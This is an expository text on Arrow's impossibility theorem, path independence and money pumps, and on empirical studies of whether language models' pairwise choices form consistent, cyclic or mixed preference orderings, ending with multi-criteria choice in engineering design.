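The first assistant is menu consistent, because it follows one fixed ordering. But the rule that produced the ordering breaks Arrow's independence condition. Suppose the three colleagues with the ranking BCA change it to BAC. A now has 16 points, B still has 15 and C has 11. Once the assistant is updated with the new ranking, it books A instead of B when both have tables, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The colleagues may find this odd, and some of them could exploit it by misreporting what they think of C. But the assistant's choices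 are still consistent under each ranking.

Unlike the first assistant, the second is not menu consistent. It picks B from all three restaurants but A when the menu is only A and B, as in the Morgenbesser joke. It does meet the version of independence in Arrow's 1951 book, which lets the choice from a menu depend only on how people rank the options on that menu. The theorem does not rule this assistant out, because its choices don't come from an ordering, since on menus of two it picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

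Arrow's 1951 version of independence of irrelevant alternatives and the modern pairwise version are equivalent when a group's choices always follow from a single ranking. Kretz and Puppe argue that Arrow's example of the dead candidate fits neither version. The example instead violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, because the sole winner becomes tied when the dead candidate is removed. Menu consistency still holds, because the winner is among those chosen from the smaller menu.

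An evaluator can therefore detect a breach of menu consistency from a log of an agent's choices. If people's rankings stayed the same throughout the log, the evaluator cannot use it to detect a breach of Arrow's independence, because that requires knowing how the overall ranking would respond if those rankings changed.

### Buchanan, Arrow and Plott on group rationality

One agent can have a preference ordering without difficulty, but James Buchanan objected in 1954 that anyone who requires a group to have one should explain why. He wrote that calling a group rational or irrational credits it with "an organic existence apart from that of its individual components". Denis (2017) quotes this passage in *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* and also reports Buchanan's view that cycles can be useful because they let the losers reopen each majority decision, whereas a final decision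 would amount to a dictatorship of the majority.

Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed the objection in a 1962 book chapter, which is online as Econlib's *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*. They start from the view that "only the individual chooses" and see no reason why the results of a voting rule should show any particular order. But they assume that each individual's ranking is transitive, in politics as well as in markets. They acknowledge that experiments on this had given mixed results, but keep the assumption because they think the order visible in economic and political life would be inexplicable without it. Buchanan, one of Arrow's best-known critics, thus objected to group rationality while assuming individual rationality, which is the reverse of the one-agent misreading.

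Arrow replied in 1963 that by "collective rationality" he had meant only that a group's choices form an ordering, which does not require a group mind. Denis, who thinks Buchanan's article misunderstands Arrow throughout, adds that an ordering ranks the options available today and does not stop a group from deciding differently tomorrow. This is a good answer to the argument that cycles are useful, but it does not show why a group's choices should form an ordering. For that, Arrow relied on the argument that the result should not depend on the path taken to reach it.

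The economist Charles Plott made this idea precise in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice* (1973). An agent can divide the options into batches, choose from each, and then choose among the winners. Its method of choosing is path independent if the final result is the same however it forms the batches. The property is desirable in software as well as in committees. For instance, a shopping agent might shortlist products one shop at a time, and its owner would not want the purchase to depend on how it grouped the products.

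Plott showed that path independence requires less than a full ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it is enough for every pair to be ranked or tied and for strict preference to be transitive, even if ties are not. For example, suppose two people rank three options CAB and BCA, and a rule puts one option above another when both people do and otherwise ties them. C is then above A, while A ties with B and B ties with C. This is not an ordering, because in an ordering those two ties would make A and C tie as well.

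Now suppose an agent keeps every option that nothing else on the menu beats. It ends up with B and C whether it considers all three options at once or starts with any two and then adds the third. If it starts with A and B, it keeps both, then drops A when C is added. If it starts with A and C, it keeps only C, then adds B, which ties with C. If it starts with B and C, it keeps both, then rejects A because C beats it.

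Avoiding cycles would not be enough, because the agent's choice could still depend on the order in which it compares the options. Suppose it ranks x above y and y above z, but x and z tie. If it compares x and y first, it keeps x, which ties with z, so it ends with both x and z. If it compares y and z first, it keeps y, which loses to x, so it ends with x alone.

Arrow's second defence of Social Ordering therefore supports only a weaker condition, which does not help much in practice. Allan Gibbard showed that under any rule that meets the weaker condition and the rest of Arrow's requirements, there is a group of people who prevail whenever they all agree, and each member can block any strict social ranking that goes against their own.

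### Whether groups can choose as individuals do

Popular accounts often summarise the theorem as a contrast between individuals and groups. Marginal Revolution's *Popularizing Arrow's Theorem II*, a 2010 blog post by the economist Alex Tabarrok, uses three stories about a shopper called Andy:

- Andy orders chocolate ice cream, then switches to vanilla on hearing that the shop has run out of strawberry.
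- He orders chocolate, then switches to vanilla on hearing that chocolate comes with free sprinkles, which he likes.
- He picks apples over bananas, bananas over coconuts and coconuts over apples.

Such behaviour would be strange in one person but can happen in groups. According to Tabarrok, Arrow showed that no decision mechanism can rule out all of these paradoxes.

The stored Borda ranking does rule them out. Removing an option does not change the order of the rest, so the first switch cannot happen. If chocolate is in first place and then rises in some people's rankings, it gains points and no other flavour does, so it stays first. The third pattern is impossible because point totals always produce an ordering. The rule also accepts every profile and has no dictator. It violates Arrow's independence condition, which none of the stories illustrates. The first story shows a failure of menu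 consistency, although Tabarrok labels it a failure of independence.

Tabarrok also writes that a group's choices have no preferences behind them that anyone could discover, even in theory. A reply on Econlib notes that this reverses the usual reading of the theorem, which runs from individual preferences to group choices. Tabarrok's claim is also too strong, because someone who watched the first restaurant assistant for long enough could work out the ranking BCA from its bookings. Tabarrok makes an exception for "special cases", but the Borda count produces an ordering for every profile. Someone who thinks Arrow's independence condition is essential will still doubt that BCA deserves to be called the group's preference, but the theorem does not show that the condition is essential.

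AIER, an economic research institute, similarly says Arrow proved that a group of people has no "will" of the kind that each person has. These claims are defensible only with Arrow's conditions added. A rule for three or more options that meets his other four conditions will fail to produce an ordering for some combinations of individual preferences.

### Whether a rational system needs a dictator

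A second popular inference is that a system can choose rationally only if one person controls it. The economists Peter Boettke and Peter Leeson wrote in 2002 that collective choices are either "democratic, but irrational" or "rational, but dictatorial", and they used the theorem to argue against socialist planning. Denis responds that Arrow treated both markets and votes as ways of combining individual preferences, and that Arrow wrote that "the market mechanism does not create a rational social choice". If the inference worked against planning, it would also work against markets.

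The inference fails for a simpler reason, because it relies on the assumption that Social Ordering and Nondictatorship are the only conditions one could give up. The first restaurant assistant has a complete and transitive ranking, and none of the seven colleagues is a dictator. Its designer gave up Arrow's independence condition instead. A designer who knows that some combinations of rankings will never occur might give up Unrestricted Domain. The theorem gives no reason to prefer any of these choices over the others.

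A "dictator" also need not be in control, as the conformist on the committee of three illustrates. When an AI agent is the only individual in the profile, it counts as a dictator however much or little power it has over people, because its ranking would match its choices either way.

### Expected utility and money pumps

Theorems about expected utility concern one agent's preferences over gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if these preferences are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy the independence axiom, the agent chooses as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function. Roughly, continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. An agent can meet all these requirements at once, for example by assigning utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 to A, B and C and maximising average utility.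 Since Arrow's theorem is about combining several orderings, it cannot show that this agent is impossible. Arrow's theorem also provides no evidence about whether advanced AI systems will have such preferences.

Money-pump arguments also concern single agents. They are meant to show that an agent with cyclic preferences can lose money through a series of trades, each of which it prefers to make. The second restaurant assistant could lose money this way if it treats each offer as a new menu of two. Starting with a reservation at B, it would pay a small fee to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. It would then have its original reservation and have paid three fees. The first assistant would not pay for the first swap, because it never prefers A to B. One weakness of money-pump arguments is that an agent that sees the whole series of offers coming might refuse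 the first one, in which case its cyclic preferences would cost it nothing.

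## Testing whether an AI model's choices fit one preference ordering

A language model's choices do not always show clearly whether it has one preference ordering. The model can give different answers to the same question, and rewording the question or reordering the options may also change its answer.

### Asking about every pair

In the usual test, the model chooses between two options at a time from a fixed list. In *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025), each option describes a possible state of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and the model is told to reply with only "A" or "B". Because models choose their words partly at random, testers repeat each question and record how often the model picks each option.

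Repeating a question does not remove a bias that affects every answer in the same way. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), the economists Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical investment portfolios labelled A and B. Several models, including Gemma 4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, chose the same label almost every time. Testers therefore show each pair in both orders and vary the wording, but the new wording has to ask the same question. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested film preferences with four wordings. One asked about a film's fit with an audience instead of its merit, and the researchers expected it to produce a different ranking.

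Researchers then give each option a score. In the Bradley–Terry model, an option x has a score θₓ, and the probability of choosing x over y is e^θₓ / (e^θₓ + e^θᵧ). This is Luce's formula for two options, with e^θ as the weight. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, in which each option's value fluctuates around an average from one question to the next, and the option with the higher value at that moment is chosen. Both models put all the options in one ranking. To check the fit, researchers hold some pairs back, calculate scores from the rest, and see how well those scores predict the choices in the held-back pairs.

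They also count cycles, which requires a baseline. A model that flipped a fair coin for each of the three pairs in a triple would produce a cycle in two of the eight possible results, or 25% of the time. The film study compares its cycle rates with those from coin flips and from choices simulated using the fitted Bradley–Terry scores. The simulated choices show how often cycles would appear if the model had one ranking and sometimes departed from it by chance.

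A test that forces a choice cannot show that a ranking is complete. If a model splits evenly between two options, it may rank them equally or not rank them at all. Improving one option slightly can help tell these cases apart, because an indifferent agent should then prefer the improved option.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

Suppose a model chooses A over B in 70% of trials and B over C in 60%. If it has one scale of scores, and its choices depend only on the gap between two scores, then it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time, because the gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B. Let P(x, y) be the probability of choosing x over y. The general condition, called strong stochastic transitivity, is that whenever P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both at least ½, P(x, z) is at least the larger of the two.

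| How often A beats C | Is there a majority cycle? | Does strong stochastic transitivity hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | No | Yes |
| 65% | No | No |
| 35% | Yes | No |

The condition applies to the true probabilities, which testers can only estimate. An option that truly wins 70% of the time will often win 12 or 16 trials out of 20, so small violations appear by chance even when every choice comes from one ranking. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that a claim of intransitivity in human subjects needs evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt". Testers of AI models can simulate choices from a single noisy ranking and check whether the model's violations are larger than the simulated ones.

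Even a real violation of strong stochastic transitivity does not always rule out a single ranking, because the noise may be greater for some options than for others. Suppose the values of A, B and C average 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 2. Under the Thurstonian model, A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, but A beats C only 83% of the time, which violates the condition even though there is one ranking, ABC. A well-established cycle is stronger evidence against a single ranking, because the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time in this model, so the true probabilities can never form a cycle.

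### Tests in which one ranking fits well

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, showing each pair in both orders. More capable models were more decisive and produced fewer cycles, and in the largest models under 1% of sampled triples were cyclic. A single scale of scores also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. The researchers concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

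In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models in four domains: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. In the first three, the options were numbers of lives saved in different groups. The fitted scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and between 88.9% and 100% for each combination of model and domain.

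Zhou and Ackerman then asked whether these rankings affect what the models do. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Judges preferred the work written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred work written under a direct instruction to make an effort 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to do better work. A ranking that predicts a model's answers to forced-choice questions may have little influence on its other behaviour.

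Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between portfolios described by their expected return and risk. When a model's first two comparisons among three portfolios implied a ranking, the third agreed with it 85.7% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The same models did much worse on Luce's "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which is a different condition from Arrow's, with scores from 0.122 to 0.920 out of 1. To test it, the researchers added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two and checked whether the odds of choosing one of those two over the other stayed the same. A threefold change in the odds gives a score of 0.5. The odds can change this much without reversing which portfolio the model prefers, so a low score is compatible with a stable ranking.

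Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested another independence condition, the one from expected utility theory, along with completeness, transitivity and continuity. Models satisfied these axioms more often when they could reason before answering.

### Improving an option step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, suspected that a fixed list of options makes models look more coherent than they are. They took 100 statements, most of them value-laden, and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had models choose between each version and each of the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. Against any given statement, a coherent model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one. If a model chooses version 4 in 18 of 20 trials against some statement but version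 5 in only 16, it fails for that series of seven.

This is closely related to strong stochastic transitivity. If the model prefers version 5 to version 4 when it sees them together, and version 4 beats the other statement 90% of the time, then version 5 should beat that statement at least 90% of the time. The models preferred the better version in 97.3% of direct comparisons. But across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the series rose without a dip, with individual configurations ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%.

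A single small dip in the win rate counts as a failure, even if the rate rises at every other step. But a model passes if it always chooses the statement, or never does, whichever version it sees. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but only 58% of its series showed a statistically significant trend.

Ajayi and colleagues did not find that larger models are more coherent. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1% of the time and the larger standard GPT-5.4 only 41.3%. Reasoning raised Mini's pass rate to 74.3%, the standard model's to 58.6%, and that of Nano, the smallest version, from 25.3% to 58.2%.

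Numerical judgments can be inconsistent too. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for quantities such as how much a person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel. The answers contained large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. But consistency here requires more than an ordering, since a model could always rank the same hotel first while giving incompatible figures for how much better it is.

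### Several orderings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) proposed in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a model's inconsistent choices may come from several rankings that are each consistent. Language models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, so a model might answer from different points of view on different occasions.

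Suppose a model answers like the three voters in the majority cycle, following the ranking ABC in a third of its answers, BCA in another third and CAB in the rest. It will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. These majority choices form a cycle even though each answer follows a consistent ranking.

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on four sets of 50 items:

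- **Moral Machine:** which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice.
- **Jokes:** which of two jokes is funnier.
- **City populations:** which of two US cities has more people.
- **Half-lives:** which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life.

The researchers presented all 1,225 pairs of 50 items in both orders and with four different prompts, using random letters as labels. They measured how far each model's choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, and compared this with the same measure for 1,000 simulated data sets based on a single noisy ranking. The simulation required only that the probability of choosing an item never fall as its lead over the other item grows, and did not assume the Bradley–Terry formula.

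A single noisy ranking failed this test in nearly every case. It also failed when the researchers analysed each prompt and presentation order separately, so the inconsistency did not come only from pooling them. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

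Some of these failures were tiny. The average shortfall beyond what the simulations produced was only 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, compared with about 9 points for OLMo 3 on Moral Machine. The simulations assume equal noise for every item, so uneven noise could explain some violations that are not cycles.

The researchers then fitted a model with up to five rankings. For each answer, it draws ranking k with probability πₖ. It then flips a fair coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise chooses according to the Bradley–Terry scores for that ranking. The overall probability of choosing x over y is therefore

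pₓᵧ = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) e^θₓₖ / (e^θₓₖ + e^θᵧₖ)].

To summarise how many rankings matter, Chawla and colleagues calculated an effective number, exp(−Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ). Three rankings with equal weights count as 3, and one ranking with all the weight counts as 1. Human choices on Moral Machine gave weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which count as about 2.6. The estimates for the AI models were:

| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
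|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

An asterisk marks an estimate that the fitting procedure did not reliably settle on. Estimates close to 5 are also uncertain because, in tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

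In eight of the 28 cases, the procedure found only one ranking, but that ranking did not always explain the choices well. OLMo 3 had an estimate of 1.00 on half-lives, yet its shortfall was almost 8 percentage points, among the largest in the study. Something other than a mixture of rankings must account for that shortfall.

The researchers also tested predictions on pairs they had left out of the fitting. In most cases the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest on the Moral Machine and half-life tasks, and small or absent on the other two.

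Some of the Moral Machine rankings have a natural interpretation. The most common human ranking favors children and pregnant women, while the second favors doctors and executives over them. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the first. On the factual tasks, a second ranking is more likely to reflect confusion than a second set of values. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, and few people would want to give each of those rankings a vote.

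Chawla and colleagues say only that the models behave as if they had several rankings. They did not look for these rankings inside the models, and they acknowledge that noise correlated across items could produce similar results.

### Cycles that no mixture can explain

If every answer comes from a fixed mixture of rankings, the probabilities must satisfy

pₓᵧ + pᵧ_z − pₓ_z ≤ 1.

If a model's choices come from a mixture of rankings, the probability that it chooses x over y, plus the probability that it chooses y over z, minus the probability that it chooses x over z, cannot exceed 1, because any ranking with x above y and y above z also has x above z. An equal mixture of ABC, BCA and CAB reaches this limit exactly, since ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1. If a model chose A over B and B over C 80% of the time each, but A over C only 20% of the time, the total would be 1.4, and no mixture of rankings could produce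 it.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested both explanations. It follows an earlier test of transitivity in AI models, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025). The 2026 study showed five models pairs of short scenes, each scene violating one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which was worse. Each model made 12 sets of choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders, for a total of 60 sets. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output instead of repeating questions. They turned reasoning off because this method does not work after a model has reasoned.

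| Explanation | Sets that fit, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking that the model follows at least half the time on every pair | 36 |
| One ranking that it follows at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 |
| A mixture of rankings | 13 |

GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting one ranking, six of them at the 90% level. But in 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the two scenes changed the model's ranking or how its choices failed to form one.

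These results can be consistent with the success of mixtures in the study by Chawla and colleagues, because the two studies used different tests. Wasson and colleagues required a mixture to reproduce all 21 probabilities in a set, for one wording and one presentation order. Chawla and colleagues pooled several prompts and both orders, and tested whether a mixture predicts choices better than one ranking does, which it can do without being exactly right.

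### Why the studies disagree

Averaging answers from different conditions can hide cycles or create them. In the table below, each percentage is how often a model chooses the first option of the pair. The first example comes from Wasson and colleagues, and the second is a hypothetical example of the reverse.

| Condition | A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, first set | 90% | 60% | 90% | ABC |
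| Example 1, second set | 20% | 90% | 0% | BCA |
| Example 1, average | 55% | 75% | 45% | Cycle |
| Example 2, first set | 80% | 80% | 20% | Cycle |
| Example 2, second set | 40% | 40% | 90% | Cycle |
| Example 2, average | 60% | 60% | 55% | ABC |

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings, and these four models' rankings were almost identical. For three of the four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Mazeika and colleagues combined the two presentation orders before fitting their scores. This removes a simple preference for the first option, but it also makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent.

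The studies also use different standards. A scale of scores can predict most held-out choices even when many smaller inconsistencies remain, and Ajayi and colleagues found both in the same data. Their models passed the test of rising win rates only 59.5% of the time, but a formula based on the version number and the comparison statement scored 91.8% at predicting held-out choices, on a measure where random guessing gives 50%. The choice of options probably matters too, because it is easier to be consistent about options that differ greatly in value than about neighbouring versions of one statement.

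Anyone who claims that a model "has coherent preferences" should specify which options it chose between, how the questions were worded and whether it could reason before answering. People who plan to deploy an agent should test it under the conditions in which they will use it.

### What cycles mean for Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem does not predict that AI models will produce cycles, so cycles in a model's choices do not confirm it. A rule that meets Social Ordering never produces a cycle, whichever of the other conditions it breaks. Cycles can also arise without a mixture, such as when a chooser compares options on several attributes, as Kenneth May's human subjects did in a 1954 experiment.

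If a model follows different rankings in different answers, the researcher may be the only one who combines them, by counting the answers. This count is a form of majority voting in which each ranking is weighted by the share of answers it guides, and majority voting is known to fail Social Ordering.

The count can also hide disagreement. Suppose a model follows the ranking ABC in 59% of its answers and BCA in the other 41%. It chooses A over B 59% of the time, B over C every time and A over C 59% of the time. The majority result is ABC, with no cycle, which hides the answers that follow BCA. But these choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, which would require the model to choose A over C every time.

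Evidence that a model has several rankings means there may be rankings to aggregate, but Arrow's theorem applies only if a developer wants a general rule for combining them and the rankings can vary in the ways the proof requires.

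## Deciding whether several criteria within one agent behave like voters

An agent with one owner and one task can still have several rankings to combine, because it may judge its options by several criteria. Putting criteria in the place of people gives the serious version of the claim that Arrow's theorem limits individual choice. Suppose a delivery robot compares three routes, A, B and C, by speed, cost and safety:

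| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A | B | C |
| Cost | B | C | A |
| Safety | C | A | B |

If the robot prefers whichever route is better on most criteria, it prefers A to B because A is faster and safer, B to C because B is faster and cheaper, and C to A because C is cheaper and safer. The three criteria rank the routes in the same way as the three voters in the majority cycle, so the robot's preferences also form a cycle.

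Giving the criteria unequal votes doesn't help. As long as each criterion has less than half of the votes, any two outvote the third and the cycle remains. If safety has exactly half, C beats A and A beats B, but B and C tie, so the result is not an ordering. If safety has more than half, the robot always follows the safety ranking, and safety is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

A cycle shows only that one way of combining the criteria fails. To apply the theorem, we also need reasons to hold the robot's criteria to all of Arrow's conditions, and writers in several fields have disagreed about whether such reasons exist.

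### Cycles in people's choices

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, looked for cycles of this kind in people. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. They never saw all three together and could not answer that they were indifferent. Fishburn, in *Nontransitive Preferences*, gives the descriptions:

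| Attribute | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | x (very intelligent) | y (intelligent) | z (fairly intelligent) |
| Looks | y (very good looking) | z (good looking) | x (plain) |
| Wealth | z (rich) | x (well off) | y (poor) |

Seventeen students chose x over y, y over z and z over x, each time taking the partner who was better on two of the three attributes. The other 45 made transitive choices.

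The 17 students out of 62 who cycled were probably counting attributes, as May thought, because they all had the same cycle. Coin flips would have produced cycles at a similar rate (25%, compared with the 27% observed), but about eight students would have had this cycle and about eight the opposite one.

May also argued from Arrow's theorem that we should expect an individual's preferences to be intransitive when criteria conflict, so in many economic situations no utility function describes them even approximately. The theorem does not support so strong a conclusion, because it predicts intransitivity only for people who satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions. Most of the students had transitive preferences, even though May had designed the options to produce a cycle. They may have cared mainly about one attribute, or considered how large the differences were.

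Later work makes cycles look less common. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined more than 20 studies of intransitive choice in humans and animals and argued that unambiguous evidence of it is lacking. *Transitive Mate Preferences* reports another study of choices between romantic partners, in which people made each kind of choice repeatedly. The four models that assume transitive preferences all explained the choices better than the four that allow intransitive ones.

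Some writers think cyclic preferences can be reasonable anyway. In *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, Nurmi compares three universities by research, teaching and outside impact, with the same three rankings as the robot's routes. He argues that if the criteria matter about equally, it is natural to prefer the university that is better on most of them. Fishburn also believes a cycle can express what a reasonable person really feels.

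One of Fishburn's own examples shows what this way of choosing leaves out. Four gambles pay different prizes in four equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| Second | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| Third | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Fourth | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

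Each gamble beats the next in three of the four states, and the fourth beats the first in three. The preferences of someone who ranks the gambles by counting states will therefore form a cycle. But in each comparison, the gamble that wins more states pays $1,000 more in those three and $3,000 less in the other, so the differences cancel. All four gambles offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, and a person who noticed this would have little reason to pay to exchange one for another.

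Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) note that most people want their choices to be transitive and are disturbed by evidence that they aren't. One practical penalty of intransitivity they discuss is that choices between two options may not determine what to choose from a larger menu. For example, the robot can't work out from its three pairwise preferences which route to take when all three are open.

### Products with several attributes

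Kapeller, Schütz and Steinerberger go further than May in *The impossibility of rational consumer choice*, a 2012 paper that appeared in a journal the following year. They consider products with several "incommensurable aspects" and find a paradox similar to Arrow's, but they also propose a way out, based on the work of Herbert Simon and Amos Tversky. Simon described people who look for an option that is good enough on each count, and Tversky described people who go through the desirable features in turn and eliminate the options that lack them. Kapeller and colleagues say that such a method, taken to its extreme, might even give a unique and arguably rational choice. The impossibility in their title therefore concerns one traditional picture of rational choice.

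Markey-Towler (2014), in *Why do I keep going in circles?*, rejects the comparison with voting because the two problems differ in mathematical structure. He does not deny that rational choice may be impossible in reality, but he thinks the comparison fails to show it. In his version of the problem, the consumer begins with preferences over characteristics, such as weight or battery life, and has to construct preferences over products from them. He then asks which methods of construction give rational preferences.

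This setup shows a difference between criteria and voters. A voter's ranking of three candidates is taken as given, but a ranking of three phones by weight follows from their weights and the consumer's preference for light phones, and it changes only if one of those does. The consumer also knows the weights in grams, whereas a ranked ballot doesn't record how far apart the candidates are.

The difference may not be enough to avoid the theorem, because an agent can know the grams and the hours of battery life without knowing how many grams an extra hour is worth. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that people often have no common scale for such comparisons. In their example, a university is choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index, a measure based on citations, of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, and the other has an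 h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. If research and teaching are separate values with no higher value to compare them by, nobody can say whether 22 points of h-index outweigh three points of teaching. The selectors can then only rank the candidates on each criterion, and Walasek and Brown conclude that Arrow's theorem puts "severe bounds" on individual rationality in such cases. They say that relying on ranks inevitably leads to inconsistencies such as preference reversals.

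The premise may well be true of many choices, but "inevitably" is too strong. Selectors who always choose by research, and by teaching when research is equal, use only ranks and never contradict themselves. Their rule violates Nondictatorship, which may or may not matter to a university.

Walasek and Brown note, however, that attributes that serve the same value can be compared through it, even if their units differ. For example, conscientiousness and extraversion may both make someone a better teacher, so a large advantage in one can make up for a small disadvantage in the other. The same could hold for the robot's speed and cost. If a late delivery costs the company a known amount in refunds, both criteria affect profit, and the company can work out what a minute is worth.

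### Customers and criteria in engineering design

Engineers have argued about the theorem since 1996, when George Hazelrigg claimed that it "holds great importance to the theory of engineering design". He called two widely used design methods logically inconsistent and wrote that the collective satisfaction of a group of customers does not exist. In 1999 Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson replied that designers combine engineering criteria, even when many people are involved, and that Arrow's conditions are unreasonable for such criteria. Maarten Franssen answered in 2005 that combining criteria has the same structure as combining people's preferences, and that Arrow's conditions, correctly interpreted, are reasonable for criteria too.

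Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer (2013), in *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering*, point out that these writers were partly discussing different problems. Hazelrigg was concerned with the preferences of many customers, and Scott and Antonsson with a design's performance on several criteria. A company that builds delivery robots may face both problems, and an answer to one does not settle the other. Even if Scott and Antonsson are right about speed, cost and safety, the company still has to decide whose deliveries come first.

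Their argument about criteria has a flaw, however. They observe that nearly every engineering requirement takes one of three forms: less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better. They infer that engineering preferences are commonly single-peaked, a pattern that prevents majority cycles among an odd number of rankings. But it prevents cycles only if all the rankings are single-peaked along the same line, meaning that the options can be arranged in one order so that every ranking gets steadily worse in both directions from its favourite.

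Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow’s impossibility theorem*, gives a counterexample with four designs, a to d, in order of increasing power. Low weight ranks them abcd, the ratio of power to weight ranks them cbda, and low cost ranks them dabc. Each ranking is sensible and fits one of the three forms. But each of a, b and d comes last among those three on one criterion. However they are arranged along a line, some criterion therefore ranks the middle one below the other two, which a single-peaked ranking never does. Most criteria rank a above b, b above d, and d above a.

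Franssen himself noted that elections normally give every voter the same weight, whereas designers seldom consider all their criteria equally important. Gaertner replies that a designer can count an important criterion more than once, or add another closely related to it. As the robot example shows, this changes which criteria prevail, but the theorem still applies.

It also raises the question of what counts as one criterion. People come already counted, but a designer has to decide whether "safety" is one criterion or several, such as safety for pedestrians and safety for the parcel. An example that Nurmi discusses shows how much can depend on the grouping. Somebody compares two candidates for office, X and Y, by five criteria on each of three policy issues:

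| Criterion | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Better on most issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | X | X | Y | X |
| Experience | X | Y | X | X |
| Negotiation | Y | X | X | X |
| Expertise | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Contacts | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| **Better on most criteria** | Y | Y | Y | |

X wins by three to two if each criterion has one vote, but Y wins by three to zero if each issue has one vote, even though the 15 judgments are the same. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply here because there are only two options.

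Jacobs and colleagues defend the theorem's relevance with an example. A team rates three designs from 1 to 5 on yield, safety, controllability and revenue. The totals are 14, 13 and 11, so the first design wins. If the team instead gives the best design on each criterion 3 points, the next 2 and the worst 1, the totals are 8, 9 and 7, and the second design wins. They attribute the reversal to a violation of independence, because a five-point scale leaves room for two more designs that could affect the scores.

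A simpler explanation is that converting the ratings to ranks shrank the gap between the designs on safety from four points to two. The team had rated the first design "excellent" on safety and the second "inadequate". Whether the original gap deserved so much weight depends on whether "excellent" on safety is worth as much as "excellent" on yield. If it is, the team had more information than Arrow's theorem allows for. If the numbers only put the designs in order, adding the original ratings was meaningless, as Jacobs and colleagues also remark.

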